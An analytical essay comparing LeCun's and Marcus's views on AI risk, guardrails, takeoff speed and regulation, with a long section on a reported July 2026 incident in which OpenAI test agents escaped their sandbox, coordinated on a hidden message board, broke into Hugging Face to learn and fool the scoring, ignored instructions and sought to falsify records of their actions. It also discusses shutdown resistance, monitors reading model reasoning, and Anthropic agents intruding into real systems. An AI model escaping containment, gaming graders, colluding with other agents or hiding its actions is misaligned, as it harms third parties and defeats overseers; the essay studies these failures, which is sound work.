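LeCun's positive proposal is *objective-driven AI*. Engineers would add guardrails to the planning system built around JEPA, so that it rejects any plan with a forbidden outcome. One way to write the idea is:

choose the actions with the lowest total cost, provided that g(s[t]) ≤ 0 for every predicted state s[t]

Here g measures how far a state breaks a safety rule, and any value above zero is a violation. A kitchen robot carrying a knife might find that the quickest route to the table passes within a few centimeters of a child. The guardrail would reject that plan before the robot moved, and the robot would search for another.

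A language model alone has no separate step like this. Its developers train tendencies into it, but users can sometimes get around them with a cleverly worded prompt, known as a jailbreak. According to the Chinese financial site JRJ, LeCun conceded in Seoul that jailbreaks happen and that fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behavior, can hardly constrain a model completely by itself. He said it would not be easy to build systems that check safety constraints before they act, but that engineering could solve the problem. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, adds that such systems would plan the actions needed to reach a goal instead of imitating patterns in human data.

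This proposal doesn't depend on AI staying weak. In one respect it should work better as AI improves, because a more accurate world model will predict more accidents. But a guardrail can only reject harm that the world model predicts, and it also has to recognize that harm. This is difficult in LeCun's design because a JEPA describes the world in numbers, none of which is labeled "a child is hurt". Engineers would probably have to train another network to detect injuries from those numbers, and that network could make mistakes too.

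LeCun has long accepted that part of a machine's objective must be trainable, so that people can teach it to behave well without reprogramming it. In 2019 Bengio worried that a very intelligent system might foil people's attempts to set its objectives. LeCun replied that people could build an equally powerful AI to set them. He compared this second AI to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which judges whether the images produced by another network look real.

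Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the generator continues, the generator ends up producing a single kind of image that the discriminator accepts. Similarly, the more thoroughly a planner searches for the best-scoring plan its guardrail will accept, the more likely it is to find one that the guardrail approves by mistake.

LeCun expects engineers to correct such mistakes as they appear. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a goal. Russell thought this proved the opposite, because Facebook's engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. LeCun called the episode unremarkable, since every society adjusts its laws and incentives when they produce bad effects.

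The Facebook case shows that companies do give powerful systems bad objectives, and that they can replace those objectives. But Facebook's software had no way to resist the change. A planner might resist, because a new objective would keep it from achieving its current one, much as being switched off would. If people are about to tell the coffee robot to make tea instead, it will fetch more coffee if it stops them.

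By the end of the debate, LeCun thought he and Russell agreed that people must be able to change a machine's objectives. He saw little risk of anyone accidentally building a powerful machine whose objectives people could not modify. He also argued that machines should be much easier to control than people or companies, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, while laws can only reward or punish people. This is his strongest argument about guardrails, but it assumes that engineers can tell what objective they have given the machine.

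### Do trained objectives hold?

Experience with language models suggests that they often can't tell. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Some methods do better. *Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, describes training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Misbehavior fell to about zero on a test that placed the models themselves in fictional dilemmas, although the training had been about other people's problems. Training on cases much like the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. An engineer who looked only at the test could have concluded that both methods worked equally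 well.

The evidence shows that a model's good behavior on familiar cases only weakly suggests good behavior on unfamiliar ones, which resembles Marcus's complaint about networks trained only on even numbers. It does not show that trained models usually turn against people. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" despite some issues.

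LeCun can fairly cite these results against language models, since he says that training alone won't make them safe. But the same results also count against a guardrail that engineers have to train. Someone would need to show that a network trained to recognize harm in one setting still recognizes it in a very different one.

The guardrails LeCun describes are also meant for his proposed alternative to language models, and the models people use today lack them. If these models become far more capable before his alternative is ready, the guardrails will not protect anyone. For present systems, he relies instead on their limits, and he said in Seoul that current AI is "not smart enough" to control humanity, as 박 reports. If he is wrong about those limits, he may have less reason to be calm about present systems, though his plan for future machines would still stand.

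### Time to notice, and the will to stop

LeCun expects people to have time to fix whatever goes wrong. In Seoul he said that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no AI with superpowers could suddenly appear and rule over people. In 2023 he had said that a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump to intelligence far beyond the human level, was "utterly impossible".

LeCun also trusts people not to build or deploy AI they find unsafe. He said in Paris that AI will run in a data center with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." In another 2023 post, he wrote that at worst, engineers would not find a way to make such systems safe and so would not deploy them.

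Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought this last remark implied an unreasonably low estimate of the risk. But in an online discussion that year he defended LeCun against critics who said LeCun saw no threat. Christiano read LeCun as saying that the problem looked manageable, and that people could reconsider if things started to look bleak.

On this reading, the main disagreement was about how much warning people would get and how reliably companies such as Meta would stop if they could not make AI safe. Christiano thought experts should focus on how much warning there would be, since the public already doubted that companies would stop. He agreed that an extremely fast takeoff was very unlikely, but put the chance of a takeoff lasting only months above 10%, depending on the definition.

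This argument rests partly on capability skepticism, because how fast AI will improve is partly a question about its capabilities. Some evidence since 2023 supports each side. No system has suddenly become better than people at everything, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came years before forecasters expected it. Progress can be steady overall and still surprise people in a particular field. If that field is AI research, each advance could also shorten the wait for the next.

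Seeing a problem in time helps only if somebody acts on it. Meta's quick withdrawal of Galactica is a small encouraging example, but a company gives up much less by withdrawing a free demo than by abandoning a product that earns billions. Richard Mallah, another participant in the 2019 debate, warned of strong pressure to make money from AI before it was safe enough.

Bengio asked how anyone can guarantee that no single person will release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed, even if most developers are careful. "You just don't build it" works only if everybody who could build it agrees. The off switch has a similar weakness once people can download a model and run copies on their own computers, and LeCun favors releasing models this way.

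If LeCun is counting on people to notice danger and stop, he has a reason to want good ways to measure it. Christiano made this point too, saying that the claim "we will see the threat and stop" supports tests for risk and institutions able to slow development, whereas a claim that no threat exists would not.

### Good AI against bad AI

If a dangerous system escaped human control anyway, LeCun expects other AI systems to stop it. In 2019 he wrote that a machine designed only to neutralize an evil superintelligence would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialized machines always beat general ones. Zador imagined "protector robots", at least as well armed as the coffee robots and built only to stop other robots from killing people.

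Russell found this "frankly terrifying". Bengio took Russell to mean that the protectors would have weapons and could themselves have the wrong objectives. LeCun compared them to police officers with authority only over AI systems and never over people. But limiting a machine's authority means giving it the right objective, so the protectors would raise the same problem they were supposed to solve.

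The claim that specialized machines always win has also proved wrong. A chess program may still beat a chatbot at chess, but general-purpose language models reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a year after Google DeepMind's specialized systems reached silver.

In Seoul, LeCun made a more modest argument about computer security. According to JRJ, he said AI might eventually give defenders the advantage, because they usually have more resources than attackers and can share information more openly. This is plausible for ordinary cybercrime, where a bank can survive an occasional theft and fix the weakness that allowed it. A defense against catastrophe has to meet a much higher standard. Even with a 99.9% chance of stopping each attack, it would have a 63% chance of letting at least one through in 1,000 independent attempts.

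Similar computing resources may not help a defender who has more to protect or needs longer to respond. LeCun himself gave an example when he argued that people could physically attack even a superintelligent machine. A virus, he pointed out, is infinitely less intelligent than a human but can still kill one. By the same reasoning, an AI system could do terrible damage to humanity without outthinking it, and could defeat a smarter defender.

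### How strong is the whole case?

LeCun made his most sweeping statements in an October 2026 interview with *Fortune*. Both Forlini and Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, report that he said he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, which he blamed on badly designed safeguards. The headline applied the phrase to human extinction instead, but it is still a fair summary of his view, since he wasn't worried about extinction either.

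Much of the interview was about people who disagree with LeCun. He called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded" and said that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI, was "super toxic" and made its followers in AI companies paranoid. These remarks don't help settle whether an AI system will keep to its objective or whether a warning of danger will come in time.

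His account of why company leaders talk about danger has also shifted. In May he told Axios to ignore chief executives because they have an interest in exaggerating the power of what they sell. In October he called their talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both claims could be true if the executives misjudge their customers, but then the warnings are weak evidence that the executives are using fear to sell.

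LeCun's argument that the warnings themselves do harm is stronger. He told Axios that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. That is a good reason to avoid exaggeration, but it doesn't show that the warnings are wrong.

His arguments are stronger together than separately. For people to lose control permanently, a machine would need a reason to seek power, its guardrails would have to fail, people would have to notice too late or fail to act, and the defending systems would have to lose. If, for illustration, each of these had an independent 10% chance of happening, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 10,000.

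But the failures probably aren't independent. A flaw that gets past a guardrail may also get past the people who test it, and a defending AI trained in the same way may share it. If the first failure has a 10% chance, and each of the other three has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 1.25%, or 1 in 80. That is 125 times the figure for independent failures, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. LeCun's arguments give good reasons to think that extinction is unlikely, but not to be as certain as he is.

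## One incident, two readings: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Marcus and LeCun both deny that the agents had ambitions of their own. Marcus concluded that the industry should slow down, while LeCun concluded that OpenAI had contained its agents poorly. Investigators' reports from August support parts of both accounts but contradict both men's claim that the agents were following instructions.

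### How a test turned into a break-in

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular security flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret code, called a flag. OpenAI ran it with tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release caused most of the trouble. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI left out many of the safeguards it gives its customers' versions.

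Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in an internal service they all used, and began leaving messages there.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what followed. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' messages and written reasoning. They count about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some coordinated the others, and many specialized in one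 part of the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 4–5 | Heavy use by agents knocks out the internal service, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| July 8 | With the tests running again, agents set up a new message board |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
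| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| July 16 | Hugging Face makes the break-in public |
| July 19 | Agents gain control of an OpenAI research cluster, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its own agents were responsible |

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Scientific American described the damage disclosed so far as limited.

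### An attack for nothing

OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents had been after the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in this. The agents had found a way to work out the flags within hours, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a scoring program to check how they had gotten each flag and to fail any agent that had cheated.

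The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's version checked only whether the flag was correct, so they could have passed days earlier by handing in what they had, and attacking a real company did not raise their scores.

The figures on motive are rough. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyze most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators warn that its analysis contained mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

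### What the two men said

In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, written soon after OpenAI's announcement, Marcus was somewhat reassured that the system had not set its own goal and was "just trying to cheat on a test". He noted that OpenAI had switched off guardrails that might have prevented the attack, and he repeated an engineer's complaint that the company's statement read like marketing. But he expected more such incidents, because every guardrail anyone has built so far has had holes. He wanted the industry to slow down, or to pause until it had fixed its safety problems, and thought it would do so only if the law clearly held companies liable for the harm they cause.

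In the interview that *Fortune* published on October 1, LeCun told Forlini, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He said the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI companies lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had similarly called the break-in the responsibility of OpenAI's management.

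Neither Marcus nor LeCun thinks the machines rebelled. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) also objects that the word "rogue" unhelpfully treats software like a person. The two men disagree about what to expect from the companies. LeCun sees the incident as a mistake that competent engineers would not make, while Marcus expects the companies to keep making it.

### Were the agents following instructions?

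Marcus also wrote that the system was following instructions. He wrote this a month before the detailed reports came out, while LeCun spoke about five weeks after them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that the agent would fail if it used any other approach. Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in.

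LeCun's statement is closer to the truth if "asked" means "rewarded". OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced elaborate cheating, which became more common during the run. The engineers had rewarded something other than what they asked for, which is the kind of mistake Russell had warned LeCun about.

The break-in also resembles Russell's coffee robot because a harmless goal, passing a test, gave the agents a reason to collect passwords and take over computers. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a general interest in gaining such access. LeCun's answer to Russell was to add a penalty. These agents expected a penalty for cheating, a failing mark, and responded by trying to make the cheating look legitimate. LeCun can reply that they were language models, and that a written instruction is not the kind of guardrail he has in mind.

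The claim that the agents had no ambitions of their own holds up better, but many of them worked for the group more than for their own test results. Some deliberately risked their own chance of passing so that the others could learn something, and one described this in its reasoning as altruistic. They had picked up a new goal from other agents that nobody at OpenAI had given them, though they had not invented a grand aim of their own. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication grew out of training in which agents learn to work in teams. This weakens Marcus's reassurance in July, since a system can end up pursuing a goal its makers didn't choose even if it doesn't invent that goal itself.

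The agents were inconsistent about which actions they ruled out. One proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, and another vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person. Yet an agent with the same name as the objector had found the first way into Hugging Face. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried to.

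### Was it preventable?

LeCun is largely right here. OpenAI already had software that reads its models' reasoning and flags bad behavior, but had not used it on this test. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. These are the company's own results, and it had improved the monitoring software with hindsight. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the safeguards worked.

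A hundredfold reduction may also be less reassuring than it sounds. Cutting 700 attackers by a factor of 100 leaves seven, and a single agent found the login details that made the attack possible. But seven agents might have achieved nothing, because much of what the 700 achieved came from pooling their work.

"Horribly designed" is harder to judge. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. But OpenAI had connected the sandbox to a service that could reach the internet, and one of its teams had seen an agent get online without permission more than six weeks before the break-in. The managers who dealt with the July outage did not understand how much the agents were communicating. They had the service rebuilt, then restarted the tests, and within about a day the agents had found new ways out.

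That sequence counts against LeCun's argument that people will notice faults in time and repair them. Somebody noticed, but the people in charge did not grasp what it meant. Afterwards OpenAI behaved more as he would expect, pausing part of the training of its newest models, keeping its largest planned training run on hold and extending its monitoring. Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected the intruders and shut them out, which fits his view that defenders will have good AI too. By then, though, many of the attacking agents had already stopped running for some other reason.

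### The same failure elsewhere

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Neither Anthropic nor the organizations had noticed at the time, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*. Horne's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) describes one case in which a model uploaded malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said that its containment had failed, whereas OpenAI's models had broken through theirs. LeCun's description of leaky sandboxes therefore fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's.

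Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth incident at Anthropic in September. That month, researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

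Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing about 141,000 test runs, a rate of about one incident per 47,000 runs. A single run is very unlikely to cause an incident, but a million runs at that rate would produce about 21.

LeCun can say, perhaps correctly, that each of these was preventable. But his calm is justified only if companies will also prevent incidents like them, and he told Forlini that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. If that is true, the people he relies on to notice danger and hold back are not very good at it. He could still point to the limits of present AI, but then his calm would depend on doubting what AI can do after all. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's way of testing was normal and had been for years, but that the models had become more capable.

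### The recall

On October 9 *The New York Times* reported another set of incidents at Anthropic. The company's agents had meddled with government websites during testing, according to Moon (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The next day Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, called on the US government to take such agents off the market until companies can fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes". He had long thought that OpenAI was handling the problem badly, and seeing it at Anthropic too convinced him that nobody's current agents could be trusted. He compared the Trump administration's request for more disclosure to asking criminals to file monthly reports on their crimes.

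In his 2019 debate with Russell, LeCun assumed that engineers would build safeguards into AI, but Marcus now thinks that companies are selling AI systems whose safeguards don't work.

However, the evidence for a recall has a gap, because most of these incidents happened in tests. OpenAI's tests had important safeguards switched off, while a recall would remove products that have those safeguards. Marcus's best answer is that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the agents in the July attack, was already available to the public, and that people keep finding ways around guardrails.

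A car recall ends when the maker replaces a known part. Nobody has identified the part to replace here, so a temporary recall could last for years. Marcus does not define "open-ended", so the demand might cover Claude Code, which he has called the biggest advance since the language model. No government could recall models that people have already downloaded.

### Dangerous because it was competent

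In 2023 Marcus worried about "mediocre AI" that people trusted too much, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were good at hacking. They found flaws that the makers of widely used software had missed, and they organized hundreds of participants. Weaker agents would have failed the test without affecting anyone outside OpenAI. Marcus conceded in July that the incident showed the hacking ability of Mythos, an Anthropic model, was "no fluke".

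Marcus's argument from unreliability can still explain the event, but only if "unreliable" covers disobedience as well as error. The agents ignored their instructions and also misjudged how OpenAI would score them. More accurate agents might have handed in their flags and stopped, but they would still have cheated. More obedient agents would have reported that the task was impossible. Greater skill without greater obedience would make the next break-in worse, which is awkward for Marcus because he has never complained that the machines are too smart.

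One of the investigators is more alarmed than either man, and in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last one people get. The investigators could reconstruct the attack because the agents wrote out their plans. At least 20% of the agents whose records they studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions to fool the scoring program, but they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. If later agents learn to disguise it too, people will have much less of the warning that LeCun is counting on.

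## What each asks governments to do

Marcus wants AI companies to get a regulator's permission before they offer a system to a very large number of people, and to pay for the harm it causes. LeCun accepts rules for finished products, but he opposes controls on research, on releasing models and on who may use them. Both give the same reason, that a handful of companies should not control AI.

### A license for very large launches

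On May 16, 2023, Marcus testified to a US Senate subcommittee beside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. He said he had turned from technical writing to policy that February because of Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that had told a reporter to get a divorce. Companies had pulled two earlier systems, Tay and Galactica, when they misbehaved. Microsoft kept Sydney on the market, which Marcus took as a sign that he could not count on companies to withdraw a bad product.

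Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific rules in plain English, as Hendrix (2023) records in *Transcript*. Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new medicines, for an agency that could call products back, and for research money to make AI more trustworthy. He added details during the hearing and four weeks later in *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023). Put together, his scheme works like this:

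1. A group that wants to try out a system on a small scale for research registers it and has few other duties.
2. A company that wants to launch a system on a large scale submits a safety case, which is a documented argument that the benefits outweigh the harms.
3. Outside scientists examine the safety case and can demand more data or more safeguards.
4. If the case is good enough, the company gets its license.
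5. After the launch, independent auditors check the system for problems such as bias and false medical advice.
6. If serious problems turn up, the agency can take the product off the market.

His example for the third step was AutoGPT, a program outsiders had built on OpenAI's technology that could write code and use the internet by itself. Marcus wanted an external agency to ask the makers of such programs, before release, how they would deal with the security risks. The recall he demanded in October 2026 would use the power in the sixth step.

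Marcus did not fix the number of users at which a company would need a license. He spoke of 100 million people, and suggested that companies could launch to one million or ten million first to find problems sooner. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in a million. A trial with a million users would have a 63% chance of producing at least one case, and a trial with ten million would produce about ten. Launching to 100 million people without a smaller trial would harm about 100. Small launches offer less protection against crime, because one criminal among the first million users may be enough to cause serious harm.

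The comparison with medicines is weak because nobody can list everything people will do with a chatbot. A drug company names the disease its drug treats, so reviewers know which benefits and side effects to measure. Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that the same AI tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Reviewers would have to choose which uses to test, and they might leave out a harmful one.

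### Altman's license was for other models

Altman also asked for a licensing agency, and senators were delighted to hear a company ask for regulation. But he wanted licenses for models above a certain level of capability, such as the ability to help create new biological agents or manipulate people's beliefs. He said a limit based on the computing used in training would be easier to apply but less accurate. He told Hirono that he did not have the models of 2023 in mind.

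Marcus's rule would have covered ChatGPT because so many people used it, while Altman's would not have. A company gives up little by supporting strict rules for products it does not sell yet. Altman's rule does have the advantage of covering a model that can help design a pathogen, which is dangerous even if it has only one user. Marcus's rule fits the danger he cared about most, mediocre AI that everybody uses.

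Montgomery presented IBM's position that governments should set rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest. She did not want a new agency or, in most cases, licensing. Of the three witnesses, she came closest to what LeCun would say four months later.

In his June essay "Two Models of AI Oversight", which reappeared as *Controlling AI* (Marcus, 2023), Marcus warned about *regulatory capture*, in which rules end up serving the companies they were meant to restrain. He had sat three feet from Altman and thought him at least partly sincere, but he didn't think this mattered because, as he understood it, Microsoft could do as it pleased with OpenAI's models. He worried that the government would write its rules with the companies and leave everyone else out. He wanted scientists, ethicists and civil society to help write them.

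### An agency for the whole world

A month before the hearing, Marcus and the AI researcher Anka Reuel had proposed an international agency for AI in *The Economist*. He told the Senate that it might resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory, but work on AI safety. CERN's member countries pay for research that none of them could easily afford alone, and it has no policing role. Altman instead mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. In his June essay, Marcus welcomed a call by the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, for AI institutions of both kinds.

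Marcus thought companies had a commercial reason to agree. Training a model is expensive, and if some 190 countries each made their own rules, a company might have to train a separate model for each of them. He said the question of how such a body would get its authority was above his pay grade. Altman suggested the United States could use its influence over the supply of advanced chips.

Chips are a sensible place to start because inspectors can count them. A trained model, however, is a computer file, which is much easier to smuggle than uranium. An international research laboratory would avoid this problem, but it would have no power to restrict what others do.

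### From a pause to the courts

In March 2023, Marcus signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. When Senator Josh Hawley brought it up, Marcus said he supported the letter in spirit but not literally. He wanted companies to hold back large launches until they had good safety cases, but did not insist on stopping the research. He agreed with Senator Cory Booker that a pause was unrealistic, and said he had signed to draw attention to the problem.

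Hawley also proposed letting people sue. Marcus thought lawsuits, which can take ten years or more, would be too slow and would leave gaps. A court can deal with a false statement about one person, but no law clearly covered a foreign government that produced billions of false statements. He wanted other tools in addition to lawsuits. In his written answers, he asked for a law that would hold companies responsible for harm they cause indirectly, for instance when criminals use their models to run armies of bots. He also wanted licenses and watermarks for all deployed generative AI, so that victims could trace the harm to its source.

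Tracing harm to the company responsible gives that company more reason to prevent it. Suppose a system has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in damage, an expected loss of $5 million. If victims can identify the company and win in court only one time in five, the company expects to pay $1 million. It then has a financial reason to spend only up to $1 million a year on prevention, although society would benefit from spending up to $5 million. Better tracing would narrow this gap, but it would not help with a disaster so large that the company could never pay for it.

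LeCun told senators that September why half of this plan would be difficult. Companies can hide a watermark in a picture or a recording if the whole industry agrees on a standard, but he knew of no easy way to hide one in text, the medium Marcus worried about most.

Congress never created the agency. By the time of the Hugging Face break-in, Marcus was relying much more on liability to slow the industry down.

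### What LeCun would let governments regulate

LeCun testified to another Senate committee, the Select Committee on Intelligence, on September 19, 2023, as Meta's chief AI scientist. The chairman, Mark Warner, asked whether the public should simply trust companies to test their own models. LeCun answered that this is why regulations exist, according to the committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). His examples, driving assistance in cars and software that analyzes medical images, are both finished products with a definite purpose.

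In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), LeCun welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements, safety measures and standards for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. He also called for democracies to agree on common standards. He was speaking for Meta, but his statement is inconsistent with opposing all regulation.

LeCun opposes controls on the technology before anyone has turned it into a product. In October 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive. A month earlier he had told senators that a basic model is infrastructure, like the software that runs the internet, and is not very useful until somebody adapts it to a particular job. Suppose a company adapts a free model to read X-rays. A medical regulator can test the finished program on thousands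 of X-rays and reject it if it misses too many tumors. The people who made the basic model could not have run that test, because they did not know anyone would use it for X-rays.

The European Union's AI Act began with roughly this idea and set its strictest rules for listed high-risk uses. LeCun told the committee that some of the law's principles were probably good, though he said he knew it only superficially. He added that European startups objected to its details. In the online quarrel that November over whether the act should also bind the makers of general models, LeCun defended Cédric O, a former French minister who had joined the AI startup Mistral. In Marcus's view, O had arguably reversed his position on regulation. The final law exempts systems developed solely for scientific research but puts duties on companies that sell general-purpose models.

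The line between technology and product is harder to draw than LeCun suggests. ChatGPT is both a general model and a finished product, and people use it for medicine, law and homework. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified alongside LeCun, also favored starting with rules for each sector, but thought language models fell into a murky area. LeCun's own statement goes beyond regulating products, since the red-teaming standards it supports apply to the model itself. Neither rules for products nor the license Marcus proposed in 2023 would have covered the research model behind much of the July 2026 break-in.

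In June 2026 LeCun also attacked the US government for blocking foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos 5. At a trade fair in Paris he compared this to banning the printing press, as Kitson (2026) reports in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said. LeCun is no friend of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so he was not doing the company a favor. His objection to regulation therefore extends beyond the slogan about research and products to governments deciding who may have access to a technology.

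The printing press is a good comparison for a model that explains chemistry or translates a textbook, but not for an agent that can break into a company's servers, because a reader still has to act on what a book contains.

### Why he wants the weights open

LeCun favors *open weights*, in which a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. He usually says "open source", a broader term that also covers the program code. He told the senators that the code for Llama, Meta's language model, was simple and not very original, and that the weights were the valuable part. He wanted openness not to be "regulated out of existence", but he did not want the law to require it.

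LeCun argues first that openness makes models safer because more people can look for faults. Meta's testers spent thousands of hours trying to make Llama 2 produce dangerous material. The company then gave it to hackers at a security conference and offered rewards to anyone who reported a weakness. After the release, he said, users constantly sent in reports. A closed model gets this kind of attention only from people its maker lets in.

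LeCun cares even more about who controls knowledge. He expects that people will one day get nearly everything they read through AI assistants, and that these assistants will contain all human knowledge. "That cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous," he told the committee. No single company could represent every language and culture, so he wanted many people to contribute, as they do to Wikipedia.

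LeCun made the same case in a speech at the United Nations in June 2026, which Vaughan-Nichols (2026) describes in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*. He said that control of AI assistants by a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would endanger cultural diversity, democracy and human rights. Most countries can't afford to build a leading model alone. His solution is Project Tapestry, in which each partner trains a shared model on its own archives and passes on only the resulting parameters, so it doesn't have to share the archives.

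How well this protects small cultures depends on how the project combines the contributions. If it takes an average weighted by the amount of text, a country that supplies 1% of the text would have 1% of the influence on the result, and its language could still be marginal in the model. The country could, however, download the finished model and train it further on its own archive, which it could do much less freely with a closed model.

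LeCun takes the danger of concentrated power seriously. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that in an October 2023 post he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture of the industry. He wrote that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he called a "catastrophe". According to The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward*, he thought that Hinton, Bengio and Russell were giving the lobbyists ammunition. Marcus had told the Senate that he feared something very similar, "a kind of technocracy combined with oligarchy".

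Meta had an interest in this argument in 2023, because it was giving away models while its rivals sold theirs. LeCun has kept making it since he left, which suggests that he means it. But he has given different audiences different reasons for the policy. He told American senators that openness would keep the United States ahead of its competitors. At the United Nations, he presented it as a way for other countries to escape dependence on American and Chinese companies. A free model could do some of both, but it would shrink America's lead to the extent that it helped other countries catch up.

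Open weights also spread power less than LeCun implies. He told the committee that only large companies could afford to train such a model. Everyone else can use and adapt the models a company releases, but the company decides whether there will be a next version. Tapestry would remove that dependence if it can train a model as good as the companies' models.

### California's bill

In 2024 California nearly passed a law that put these disagreements to the test. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered new versions of such models if someone spent more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations on adapting them. Here is how it would have treated four invented developers:

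| Developer | Would the bill apply? |
|---|---|
| A company spends $300 million and 2 × 10^26 operations on a new model | Yes |
| A second company spends $40 million and 5 × 10^25 operations adapting it | Yes, for the new version |
| A startup spends $2 million adapting it | No, the first company remains responsible |
| A company spends $20 million on a chatbot that gains 200 million users | No |

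Before training a model, the developer needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state's attorney general could sue.

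Marcus urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, though he thought it did far too little. It included the audits and some of the liability he wanted, but it required no license and created no agency to approve launches. Its coverage also did not depend on the number of users. The bill would not have covered the chatbot in the last row of the table, which is the kind of product that worried him in 2023. It went further than his scheme in one way, because its first duties began before training. A company would have needed a shutdown plan even for a research model it never meant to release.

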